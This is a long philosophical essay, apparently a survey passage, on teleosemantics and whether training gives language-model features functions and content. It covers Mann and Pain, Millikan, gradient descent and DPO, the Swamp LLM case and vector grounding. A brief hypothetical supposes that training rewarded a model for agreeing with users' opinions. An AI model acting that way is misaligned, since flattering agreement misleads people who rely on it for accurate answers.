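*Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2022) gives the most direct defence of teleosemantics against the hard problem. Mann and Pain argue that Hutto and Myin make two different demands when they ask for content. The first is that a state can be true or false. The second is intensionality, which means that the state represents its object under one description and not another. Hutto and Myin treat "semantic content", "correctness conditions" and "intensional" as if they were equivalent. Mann and Pain accept the first demand and try to meet it, but deny that a theory of content has to meet the second.

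Mann and Pain also concede to the critics that Dretske's and Neander's theories can reasonably be read as combining correlation with function, and they do not defend that combination. If a state merely has the function of correlating with something, perhaps it does not follow that the thing is its correctness condition. They think this problem does not affect Millikan's theory, because a mapping relation is not a correlation with a function added.

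Their argument depends on a distinction from behavioural ecology between cues and signals. Tree rings and the position of the Pole Star are cues. The rings correspond to a tree's age because of how trees grow, and the star's position corresponds to north, although neither causes the other. A navigator can use the star, but its position did not come about in order to guide anyone. A cue cannot fail, even when people misread it, because there is nothing it is supposed to match.

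A signal comes from a sender that evolved together with a receiver. Each of the receiver's responses succeeds only if the world is a certain way. Because the sender is adapted to the receiver, its function is to produce signals that match the world in that respect. For Mann and Pain, the state of affairs that a signal is supposed to match is its truth condition. Functions therefore determine which correspondence there is supposed to be, rather than turning an existing correspondence into a representation.

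This difference may not go very deep. When a dance is correct, an observer couldn't tell from the relation between the dance and the flowers whether that relation came from co-design or coincidence. Co-design contributes a standard of correctness, but Dretske and Neander also get one from function. Millikan's standard is still attractive because it concerns whether the world is as the receiver needs it to be, however the signal came about.

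A signal can be true by accident. A forager bee with a faulty sense of distance might find nectar at 1.5 kilometres but dance for two, just when another patch has come into flower exactly two kilometres away in the same direction. The bee produced the dance wrongly, but the dance is true, and the bees that follow it find nectar by luck. Millikan holds that a theory of content should explain cases like this as well as cases of error. Mann and Pain point out that hers does, because on her theory a signal is true whenever the state of affairs it maps onto obtains, even if the sender malfunctioned.

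Truth in this sense also differs from success. If there is nectar where a dance places it, the dance is true, even if it came about in the wrong way or a storm kills the bees on their way there. If the field is empty, the dance is false, even if the bees come across some clover before they reach it, as the thirsty monkey came across the pool. The damaged gland is different, because there is nothing for it to match apart from doing its job. This seems to me the best reason to think that teleosemantics supplies more than norms of biological success.

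Michael Rescorla grants that such correspondences can arise by design and guide behaviour, but sees no obvious reason why they should have truth conditions. He places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they do. Mann and Pain reply, following Millikan, that Rescorla never says what else a state would need, so a theory has no definite requirement to meet. They make the same complaint about Burge, who also distinguishes biological functioning from genuine accuracy. John Haugeland does name a further requirement, a commitment to the consistency of the things one perceives, but Mann and Pain answer that this commitment might itself be a matter of proper function.

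Burge holds that we should attribute representations to a system only where doing so helps to explain something in a distinctively psychological way. Teleosemantic theories tend to attribute them much more widely, even to plants and bacteria. Adrenaline is one example. The glands that release it evolved together with the organs that respond to it, and a racing heart is useful mainly when there is danger or exertion ahead. Millikan's theory therefore seems to imply that a surge of adrenaline after a harmless noise is false, where most people would say only that it was unnecessary.

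Some teleosemanticists accept such consequences. Peter Schulte instead borrows a test from Burge and requires the producers of sensory representations to have constancy mechanisms. One such mechanism lets us see a person as the same size when she walks away and her image on the retina shrinks. This is at least the kind of definite criterion that Mann and Pain ask for. But it restricts which organisms have representations, and it is less clear why a state should need constancy to be false.

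### Is the dispute only about the word "true"?

Mann and Pain raise the worry that the two sides of their debate may be describing the same facts in different words. Suppose bees follow a dance to an empty field. Both sides agree that dancers and followers evolved together, that the dance was supposed to correspond to nectar, and that the bees went hungry because it didn't. Millikan calls the dance false, and Hutto and Myin say that the bees missed their target.

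Mann and Pain think that the demand for intensionality rescues the debate, because intensionality is a further property that content might need. But they then argue that content does not need it. Hans Muller has suggested that there could be content to which the distinction between a thing and its mode of presentation does not apply, and Mann and Pain report that Hutto and Myin regard this suggestion as workable. If neither side insists on intensionality, the worry returns.

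An exchange about birdsong in the comments on a blog post by Hutto and Myin follows the same pattern. Eric Thomson, a neuroscientist, described how a young bird listens to an adult's song, may not sing for months, and then slowly matches its own song to the one it heard. Birds that cannot hear themselves never learn to do this. Thomson concluded that the bird's brain stores a template of the song and computes how far the bird's own singing departs from it, and that the template therefore has content. Myin did not dispute what the neurons do, but replied that listening changes the bird's brain in specific ways that affect its later learning, and that none of this requires content. He called this "specificity without specification", a phrase he credited to Ludger van Dijk.

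In the comments on *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Hutto says that Dretske and Millikan might have explained truth conditions, some weaker kind of content, or only a special involvement between organisms and their surroundings. He chooses the last, and regards the choice as one about which properties cognition really has rather than a verbal one. Myin adds that a contentless correspondence "will do all the work, at a cheaper cost". But leaving out truth conditions makes the account simpler only if they are something more than the correspondence. Millikan claims that they are not, and that to have a truth condition just is to be supposed to match a certain state of affairs.

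In *Content, Mental Representation and Intentionality*, Steiner reports that Hutto and Myin compare the change they want in cognitive science to what Galileo did for movement and Einstein for matter. Steiner remarks that announcing a revolution does not bring one about. If scientists only had to stop calling bees' dances false, the change would be small.

Part of the disagreement, according to Mann and Pain, concerns what each side wants truth conditions for. Hutto and Myin treat them as something to be explained, and take the truth of statements as the model. Millikan uses them to explain why behaviour reliably succeeds. So one way to make the dispute substantive is to ask whether the truth of a dance and the truth of a sentence are the same property. Myin says in his comments that they are not. Millikan thinks they are, and intends her theory to cover sentences, maps and graphs as well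 as dances.

Suppose a biologist watches a bee's dance and writes "There is nectar two kilometres away", when there is none. Millikan would say that the sentence and the dance are false for the same reason, which is that neither matches what it was supposed to match. For Hutto and Myin, the sentence is false because the biologist belongs to a community whose members make claims and hold one another to them, whereas the dance failed without being false. Both sides agree that the sentence is false but disagree about why. If functions can explain its falsity, there is little reason to deny that dances can be false too. But if falsity requires norms that functions cannot provide, calling only the sentence false marks a real difference between the two.

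Neither explanation is complete. Hutto and Myin have only sketched how a community could come to have such norms. Millikan has to show how functions could give truth conditions to thoughts about quarks or democracy, which did nothing to help our ancestors survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the most serious objection to theories like hers.

Millikan argues that new things can derive functions from the mechanisms that produce them. An octopus has mechanisms whose function is to match its skin to its surroundings. When they produce a pattern no octopus has ever had, that pattern has the function of matching the particular stretch of seabed where the octopus is, and it can fail to do so. She thinks learning mechanisms pass on functions to the states they produce in much this way. A state could then have a truth condition that never mattered to any ancestor,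 provided it came from a learning process with the right kind of history.

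## Is training a network a kind of selection that gives features functions?

A network develops its features through training, without engineers designing each one. It starts with random weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part affects the next, and a training algorithm adjusts them in small steps to improve the outputs. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe this as selection through learning and argue that it gives functions to some of a network's internal states. If so, a feature could have a proper function, and could fail to perform it, even though the network has no ancestors whose survival depended on that feature.

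### A step of gradient descent

In pre-training, a language model receives a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The algorithm then moves each weight w a little way against its slope:

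w(new) = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is a small number called the learning rate.

Take a toy network that has to choose between "is" and "are" after "The keys", where the text continues with "are". One weight, u, produces a feature of strength f = u in response to the plural noun. A second weight, v, turns the feature into a score z = v × f in favour of "are", and the probability of "are" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If u is 0.5 and v is 0.4, then z is 0.2, p is about 0.55 and the loss is about 0.60. The slopes are:

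∂L/∂u = −(1 − p) × v ≈ −0.18

∂L/∂v = −(1 − p) × f ≈ −0.23

With a learning rate of 0.5, u rises to 0.59 and v to 0.51, which raises the probability of "are" to about 0.575 and lowers the loss to 0.55. Training has strengthened the feature because a stronger feature makes the right word more probable.

The slope for u contains v, so the change in the feature depends on how the rest of the network responds to that feature. If v were zero, this step would not change u. The two weights are a little like Millikan's dancing bees and the bees that follow them, since each adapts to the other.

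Training a network is only partly like natural selection. Natural selection requires a population whose members differ and leave different numbers of offspring, whereas training usually involves one network, which has no offspring. The training algorithm can also calculate which small changes would help, so it doesn't try out variants and keep the best. Trial-and-error learning is a closer comparison. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever presses it more often, so a single individual changes because of the results of its own behaviour. Reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, resembles this even more closely, since the model produces whole answers and the algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable.

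A feature's past effects help explain why a trained network still has it, which is the kind of explanation that selected-effects theories of function require. One might fairly object that a single training step changes a weight because of an effect the change would have, while functions are supposed to come from effects a trait did have. But over millions of steps, the feature for plurals keeps its strength because it has repeatedly made the right verb more probable. Had it usually made the wrong verb more probable, training would have weakened or reversed it. Many training runs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps restoring it.

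### Functions without reproduction

On Millikan's theory, only copies of earlier things can get functions directly from selection. Garson drops this requirement in *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (2016). Neurons do not reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do, and Garson thinks this is enough to give them functions. He thinks learning by trial and error is also enough, as when a baby finds that a more piercing cry brings its father sooner and comes to cry that way. Nicholas Shea also thinks learning from feedback can give a state a function.

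An abstract in *ECAP12* (European Congress of Analytic Philosophy, 2026) proposes an even more permissive theory, which requires only a history of reinforcement. Reproduction and competition are optional, but they make a function more specific or its norms stronger. Gradient descent would probably qualify because it reinforces whatever lowers the loss.

The usual objection to permissive theories is that they give functions to rocks. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones persist because they are hard. Yet nobody thinks that resisting erosion is the function of a rock's hardness, or that a rock malfunctions when it crumbles. Garson first replied that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances, and that rocks on a beach don't affect one another in this way. Critics answered that rocks in a tumbler do, because they grind one another down. Garson now requires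 the members of a population to affect one another through their use of a shared resource, as animals do at a waterhole.

Features might meet this condition because they share a limited number of dimensions, so one feature can leave less room for others. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes something similar for whole strategies. In-context learning, in which a transformer works from examples in its input, appeared during training, and a strategy that relied more on the model's weights later replaced it. The two competed but also helped each other develop. Still, Garson's populations consist of separate individuals of one type, and it is hard to say where one strategy or feature ends and another begins.

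*Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff 2023) defends Millikan's requirement of reproduction against Garson's earlier account. But some odd cases meet that requirement. Garson cites an imaginary machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. Smoothness spreads because of its effect, but it is hard to believe that this gives it a function.

Millikan's theory may not exclude learning, because it also allows derived functions, like that of the octopus's new skin pattern. On Brandon Conley's account, a connection between neurons can derive a function from an evolved mechanism for producing useful connections. Roloff reports in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Garson concedes derived functions might explain how learning produces new functions. A feature could likewise derive its function from the training algorithm.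 But the algorithm has its own function because people wrote it to lower the loss, so the feature's function would depend partly on human purposes.

### Selection for and selection of

Even if training is selection, not every feature need have a function. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the point with a toy in which only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, can fall through the holes to the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* being small, because colour makes no difference to which balls get through. Similarly, selection kept the heart's thumping along with its pumping, but not for any effect of the thumping itself.

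By-products of this kind should be common in networks. Training changes weights, and the same weights produce many features, which are patterns that arise from an input. A feature can therefore persist because training preserved its weights for some other effect. Ravichander and colleagues found a likely example when they detected tense in networks that had no use for it. If tense was useful in the earlier training that produced the networks' word vectors, it resembles a whale's hip bones, which have lost a function they once had. Whether such a feature still has its old function depends on the theory of function, and Garson says it depends on what selection favoured recently.

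It is also unclear which patterns count as candidates for selection. A talk announced by Umeå University, on applying teleosemantics to an early method of turning words into vectors, addresses how to individuate vehicles of content in a network. The question is pressing for sparse autoencoders, which can split one concept arbitrarily into two features. It would be strange if each feature had its own function merely because the autoencoder's dictionary was large enough to include both.

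### Following features through training

If training kept a feature for some effect, the feature should have had that effect while training was keeping it. Researchers can test this with checkpoints, copies of a network saved at different stages of training. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) did so in *Crosscoding Through Time* for three open language models of about a billion parameters each (Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM). They used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for several checkpoints, to compare the same feature at different times.

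Their test was grammatical agreement, for example whether the model prefers "have" to "has" after "The octopi". For each feature, they estimated how much the preference for the right verb would change if they set the feature to zero. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its sizes at all three. These are the results for four features in Pythia:

| What the feature responds to | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
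| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's accuracy on the test rose from near chance to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Many early features responded to single words or parts of words, while later features more often responded to grammatical classes. This is roughly what we would expect if training replaced narrow features with more useful general ones.

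Bayazit and colleagues also removed the ten most important features for each type of sentence, one at a time, and measured the effects at pairs of checkpoints. Their estimates ranked the features' relative importance almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo, where 1 would be perfect. A simpler score, based only on how much each feature contributed to reconstructing the activations at each checkpoint, had correlations of 0.787 and 0.843. A feature's presence at a checkpoint is therefore a less reliable guide to its effects there than those estimates are, and showing that a feature persisted does not yet show what it persisted for.

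This is better evidence of function than a probe could provide, but it has gaps. Training lowered the loss on all kinds of text, whereas the test covered only verbs. Training might have kept the feature for prepositions because it helped with many other predictions, in which case its effect on verbs could be a by-product. The shares in the table also don't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones, so a feature that made the wrong verb more probable could have a large share. Finally, new features kept appearing in Pythia after its accuracy had levelled off. They may have helped with other text, or they may have been side effects of changes that did.

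A more direct test would be to change what lowers the loss and check whether the feature survives. *Strategy Coopetition* reports such an experiment on strategies rather than features. When the researchers matched the examples in the input to the item the network had to respond to, in-context learning no longer faded. Changing the data affected what training preserved, much as moving moths to darker trees might affect which colours survive. Nobody seems to have done the same for large numbers of individual features, so for most of them we can only guess whether training kept them for the effect their labels suggest.

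### Two networks with the same weights

If functions come from history, a network without the right history has none. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with Swamp LLM, an adaptation of the Swampman case. Engineers train one language model in the usual way. They give a second model random weights and never train it, but by an extraordinary coincidence its weights exactly match those of the trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the second model's states have no content. Nothing selected them, so there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. Further training could soon change this, since even a brief history of learning would start to give the states functions.

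Their other case, Lucky Pre-Training, compares two models with the same weights. The first went through pre-training and then preference tuning, a form of post-training in which people judge which of two answers is better. The second had only pre-training and reached the same weights by chance. Coelho Mollo and Millière think pre-training can give some states content, so the second model may have that content. But it lacks any content that the first model owes to preference tuning.

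The verdicts follow from the theory, but they raise a problem for it. Given the same text, the two models produce identical activations. Every probe gives the same score on both, and every intervention has the same result. A researcher would have to consult the training records to find out whether a feature has content, and the answer would make no difference to either model's behaviour. This illustrates Hutto and Myin's complaint that content based on ancestry can't be among the present causes of what a system does.

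The coincidence will never happen. Even if a network had 100 billion weights with only two possible values each, the chance of matching all of them at random would be one in 2 to the power of 100 billion. The problem also doesn't affect ordinary copies of a trained model, which have their weights because the original had them. Someone who regards teleosemantics as a theory of actual content, as Millikan does, can therefore accept the verdicts, but they are harder to accept for someone who wanted content to explain how the network works.

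The blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes an alternative that treats a thing as optimised, whatever its history, if assuming so predicts its features well. Swampman's thoughts would then have content, and so presumably would the states of the Swamp LLM. The drawback is that if atoms of gas in space happened to spell out "1+1=2" for a moment, they would mean something too. A commenter on the post replied that nothing in the gas produces or uses the message, whereas Swampman has mechanisms that do both. This reply excludes the gas, but it again explains content by present use, which did not account for error in Othello-GPT.

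### Functions from people or from present contributions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's summer 2026 meeting in Utrecht, questions the appeal to history more directly. Etiological functions are those that depend on a thing's causal history. AI systems are artefacts, whose functions often come from the people who make and use them, so the paper proposes "deployment functions". If people design, deploy or use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then that is its function, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next token. A component's function is whatever it does to help the system perform its function.

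One difficulty is that engineers usually don't know what a given feature does, so they can hardly intend it to do anything. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks therefore lack functions of this kind. The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. According to the paper, forming the plates was a function of the minerals because it contributed to that purpose.

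Deployment functions allow for error, since a feature can fail to make its contribution. The paper's main argument for preferring them is that they suit the aims of interpretability research. Researchers typically want to know how a model performs the tasks people now use it for and why it sometimes fails, but training may have stabilised its features for doing something different.

That is true of much research, but not all. Suppose training rewarded answers that users agreed with, and a feature for the user's opinion persisted because it helped the model agree. If people then use the model to get accurate answers, the feature may contribute nothing. A researcher who wants to know why the model agrees with users will learn more from what training favoured than from what the model's owners intended.

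Identical networks can still differ in content if their features get their functions from deployment. The Swamp LLM and its trained twin would not differ if people used both for the same purpose. But if one company uses a model to answer questions and another uses an exact copy to write fiction, the same feature could have different functions in the two copies, and so different contents. In a copy that nobody uses, the feature might have no content.

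Intentions also have content themselves. Garson points out that a theory of function cannot be the basis of teleosemantics if it depends on mental states with content, because the explanation would be circular. This is a serious objection to a general theory of content, but less serious for a theory about AI systems alone, which can take human intentions for granted. The features would then get their correctness conditions from people, as the mercury column did when someone engraved a scale on the glass. Hutto and Myin could accept that, but Coelho Mollo and Millière want meaning that does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

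Other accounts use neither history nor intentions. Robert Cummins defined a component's function as its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. The Othello features have functions in this sense because they contribute to predicting legal moves. But under this definition, a part that stops contributing, like the damaged pineal gland, loses its function and so cannot malfunction.

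Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Situated Neural Representations* (2022), tries to explain malfunction without appealing to history. He defines a function as a stable contribution to an organism's goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A part can malfunction because some other members of its type can perform the function. A language model is not an organism and has no such goals, but Piccinini extends functions to the artefacts that organisms build and use. A feature might therefore have a function because the model helps people, however the model was trained, though the standard it is held to would again come from outside the network.

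### Could a network have Ur-intentionality?

Suppose training does give the plural feature the function of responding to plural subjects. If the feature is active for a singular subject and the model writes "are", Hutto and Myin would say that the feature has failed at its function without being false, like the bee's dance that leads to an empty field. Mann and Pain could answer that training shaped the weights that produce the feature together with the weights that respond to it, and that this kind of co-design gives a signal its truth condition on their theory.

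If Hutto and Myin are right, the most a feature could get from training is Ur-intentionality, which is directedness without content, and they probably would not grant a network even that. They consider the worry that such directedness is just a stimulus-response mechanism. Drawing on the philosopher Fermín Fulda, they reply that "living, adaptive agents that are not slavish responders" can fall between mechanisms and thinkers. A language model is not alive, and its weights do not change in ordinary use. It does adjust its answers to what comes earlier in a conversation, but by applying the same fixed weights to a longer input.

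Hutto and Myin mention life when answering an objection, but they do not say that Ur-intentionality requires it. If a history of selection is enough, and learning counts as selection, then a trained spam filter is directed at spam in the way a bee is directed at nectar. If an agent must also be alive, then selection alone does not explain directedness, and Hutto and Myin need to explain what life adds. Thompson's kind of enactivism explains this in terms of self-maintenance, but Hutto and Myin rely on selection.

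## If features have functions, do those functions concern the world or only text?

If training gave the plural feature a function, that function is fairly easy to identify, because whether a sentence has a plural subject is a fact about the network's input. The rain feature's function is harder to identify. Passages about rain activate it, including passages from novels and mistaken forecasts, so it may be active when the weather is dry. Its function might be to respond to a certain kind of text, to what the writer believes about the weather, or to the weather itself. Which of these is its function determines when the feature would be wrong.

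Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some features of language models have functions that concern the world. They first posted the paper in April 2023 and published a revised version in February 2026. The title refers to the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them is about. A language model that learns from text alone seems to be in the same position. Adding pictures would not be enough, because the model would turn them into more vectors, which would also need a connection to the world.

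### Causes and functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing through a causal chain, and a selection process must have preserved the state because it carried that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use uranium to show how long the chain of causes can be. Most people can think about uranium even though they have never handled it or measured its radioactivity. They learned about it from teachers and books, which relied on earlier books and, eventually, on the chemists who studied the metal. A language model is at the end of a similar chain. If uranium had been lighter than lead, chemists would have written different things about it, the training text would have been different, and so would the model's weights. The weights therefore carry some information about uranium.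 A person who reads about uranium has at least seen and lifted other metals, whereas everything in the model comes through text. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this complete dependence on text is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they don't think it breaks the chain.

Most of the dispute is about the second condition. In pre-training, the loss depends only on how well the model predicts the next token, so predicting tokens may look like the only job a feature could have. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply by distinguishing a part's proximate function, which is its immediate job, from its ultimate function, which is the further result that job serves. For example, a heart valve closes to keep blood moving in one direction, which in turn keeps oxygen reaching the brain. Predicting tokens could likewise be how a model gives true answers. Experiments show that the statistics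 of the training text strongly shape what models do, but this is compatible with a further function, because using those statistics may be how the model performs it.

The distinction allows for functions that concern the world but does not show that any exist. A further result is part of a feature's function only if it helps explain why training preserved the feature. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a separate argument for each phase of training.

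### Training for accurate answers

Their main argument is about post-training. In a toy case, developers tune a model for factual accuracy by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that uses pairs of answers to the same question. One answer in each pair is marked as preferred, and here the accurate answer always is. If *a* is the preferred answer and *b* the other, the loss is:

L = −ln σ( β × [ ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) − ln(p(b)/p₀(b)) ] )

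Here p is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability it assigned before tuning, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The number β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", and the untuned model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.3 and "Sydney" 0.6. Before tuning, p equals p₀, so the expression in square brackets is zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If tuning reverses the two probabilities, the expression becomes ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.39, and with β = 1 the loss falls to about 0.22.

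A model might have two features that affect its answers to questions about countries' capitals, one that responds to capitals and another that responds to famous cities. They favour the same answer for France but different answers for Australia, Turkey and Brazil. Training on many such questions would increase the influence of the first feature and reduce that of the second. The first gains influence because it carries information about which cities are capitals. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, it thereby acquires the function of carrying that information, and whether it succeeds depends on which city is the capital.

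The argument doesn't require the model to be very accurate. A model that often makes things up can still have features that training selected for tracking facts, just as a frog that often misses still has a system for catching flies. But the argument applies only to subjects for which the developers rewarded accuracy.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that rewarding helpful and harmless answers could also give features functions that concern the world. For example, instructions for mending a tap are helpful only if the tap stops dripping. This argument is less convincing than the one about accuracy, because people who rate such instructions usually don't try them out.

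Williams also thinks that human feedback changes a model's task. Pre-training selects against an absurd answer only to the extent that people rarely write such things, whereas human raters mark it down because it is absurd. The answer's meaning therefore helps explain why the model stops giving it.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that it would be odd for fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", to determine whether a model has content. Language models seem to produce meaningful text mainly because of pre-training. When GPT-3 appeared, it did better on a range of tasks than earlier fine-tuned models. Grindrod argues that if people ask whether models have meaningful states because the models perform so well, the answer should not depend on a step that contributes so little to that performance.

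Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and content are separate questions. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a system could produce impressive results without having any. Their argument requires only a new standard of correctness, which a procedure can introduce even if it barely improves the model. The reply is fair, since engraving a scale on a thermometer sets a standard for its readings but takes little work compared with making the glass tube. Fine-tuning has also become less marginal since Grindrod wrote, and in a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it as increasingly central to what models can do.

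A more difficult problem is that tuning may leave most features almost unchanged. If the feature for capitals already strongly influenced answers, and tuning slightly increased that influence, pre-training would still explain most of why the feature exists. Other features may never have affected the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one. DPO would then have given them no new function, and they would have at most the functions that pre-training gave them. One would therefore have to examine each feature to determine which are supposed to track facts.

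### Predicting text from its hidden causes

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pre-training. They argue that a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking what the text describes than by memorising which words follow which.

A story about five people who move between four rooms might consist of twenty sentences such as "Ann goes to the kitchen", followed by a question about where someone is. There are 20 possible sentences, so there are about 10²⁶ possible stories, far too many to memorise. But there are only 4⁵, or 1,024, ways to place five people in four rooms, so ten bits are enough to record where everyone is. A network that updates these ten bits after every sentence can answer the question at the end of any story. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the memory saved this way grows with the number of ways people can describe the same situation, which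 is enormous in ordinary language.

They support this with a 2024 result by Delétang and colleagues, who showed that minimising the loss in next-token prediction is equivalent to compressing text as efficiently as possible. With the best code, a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/8 takes three bits and one with probability 1/2 takes one. Anything that makes the next token more predictable therefore shortens the code. When a structured situation produced the text, the shortest code will tend to reflect that structure, and training will tend to favour features that reflect it too.

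Grindrod doubts that this gives a model any connection to the world. Suppose researchers trained a network on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression referred to anything. The network would probably still predict the language well and produce convincing new passages. Learning to predict text therefore does not by itself give a network functions that concern anything outside the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this conclusion, because their argument also depends on where the text came from. The hidden causes of the artificial text would be the rules that generated it, whereas the causes of ordinary text include rain, uranium and the position of people's keys.

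Their best evidence is Othello-GPT, whose board features affect its predictions of legal moves. They conclude that these features have the function of tracking the actual state of the game, and not just patterns in the transcripts. But Li and colleagues trained the network on random legal moves, so nobody had placed any discs on a board. The moves and the rules together determine where the discs would be, whereas the sentence "The keys are in the drawer" does not determine where the keys are. Othello-GPT shows that prediction can select for features that track a structure behind the text, but it does not show that they track anything that could differ from what the text implies. The stories about Ann have the same limitation, since Ann does not exist and has no actual location to track.

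Both the facts and the writer's beliefs about them shape ordinary text, but the beliefs do so more directly. In April 1912, some newspapers first reported that everyone aboard the *Titanic* had been saved. A model trained on those newspapers would predict the rest of such an article better by tracking what the editors believed than what had happened to the ship. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect pre-training to produce functions that concern the world only in limited domains, where predicting text gives the right kind of learning signal.

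They also suggest that a model might acquire such functions briefly while it processes a prompt. In one experiment they cite, the prompt paired some colour words with the codes computers use to display those colours, and the model had to give the code for another colour word. On one theory of in-context learning, the model in effect works out an objective from the examples and optimises for it during the computation, which might select some activation patterns over others. Whether the answer is right then depends on the colour. But the weights do not change and nothing rewards the answer, so the suggestion works only if that theory is true and selection within a single computation is enough to create a function.

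### Is the connection borrowed?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training is a kind of selection but asks what it selects for. A frog whose visual system responds to shadows instead of flies goes hungry. The frog needs flies, and its own states are supposed to track them. A language model has no such need, and training preserves whatever produces suitable text. When raters reward factual answers, they compare the text with what they already believe, and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from the raters. The paper adds that teleosemantics had never had to consider such a case, because in animals the need and the states that track what is needed always belong to the same organism.

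The objection combines two complaints, one about who sets the standard of success and another about how the model is connected to the things it supposedly represents. The first complaint alone is not enough to sustain the objection. A customs dog learns to find cocaine because a handler gives it a toy when it does. The dog has no use for cocaine, and its standard of success, like the model's, is set by others, in this case the handler and ultimately the law. Yet this training can give states of the dog's brain the function of detecting cocaine.

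The dog can smell cocaine, however, and Cojocariu's second complaint is that a language model has no such contact with the world, since "causal ancestry is not causal coupling". The cell in the frog's eye stops firing when someone takes the fly away, whereas putting out a fire changes nothing in a model, even though fires are among the remote causes of its weights. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars, where gravity is 0.38 times as strong as on Earth and going outside without a suit is fatal. Their use of words like "heavy" and "outside" gradually changes with their circumstances, but the model keeps recommending going outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states never covaried with the world, only with text about a world.

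One can also describe the model as out of date. A settler who had slept through the journey to Mars might wake up and make the same suggestion, and the suggestion would be wrong because of the air there. If the model's states had no content about the world, its suggestion could still kill someone, but nothing in the model would be mistaken about the air. The case shows that the model cannot correct itself without new text, which is a serious limitation, but it does not show which description is right.

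Requiring a live connection would also exclude too much. Aristotle no longer affects anyone's senses, but people can still have false beliefs about him. Cojocariu could reply that a historian has learned what a person is by meeting other people, and can use that knowledge to understand testimony about Aristotle. This is the strongest form of the complaint, because it distinguishes a long chain of testimony from one that never ends in an encounter. But it is a theory of how people learn to refer to things, and a teleosemanticist will ask why a state must begin that way to have the function of tracking something. Many current models also receive search results and instrument readings while they work. If the prompt of a model on Mars included the pressure outside the door, the model's activations would change with the pressure, although still by way of text.

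Cojocariu's own view is close to radical enactivism. On this view, a cat that tracks a mouse has a precise connection with it, built up through encounters, but no state with truth conditions. If this is right, the model lacks even the contentless directedness that Hutto and Myin attribute to the cat, and a feature's function would at most concern text.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses teleosemantics to argue that language models have difficulty meeting the requirement of a selection history. On its account, features in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together), and fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. The paper adds that a model may not need to represent the world to be competent about it, at least where understanding is concerned.

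In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant gives a related answer for whole models, treating them as philosophers treat scientific models. On this account, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers constructed, and people mostly use it to generate fictitious members of that class.

These conclusions still leave room for features to have content, because word frequencies and beliefs are as much a part of the world as rainfall. If a feature's function is to match what raters believe, it fails when they believe something else, and on a theory like Millikan's it would then be false. The ICML paper therefore differs from Coelho Mollo and Millière on what the features represent. Hutto and Myin's objection that functions do not yield truth or falsity applies equally to both positions.

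### When the raters share a mistake

Raters' beliefs usually match the facts, so telling the two positions apart requires a case where the beliefs are false. Suppose every rater falsely believes that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. The raters sincerely try to follow their instructions to prefer accurate answers, so they choose "Yes, it is visible" over "No, it is not", and training makes the first answer more probable. Afterwards, a feature that the researchers have labelled "true statement" is active whenever the model outputs the claim that the wall is visible.

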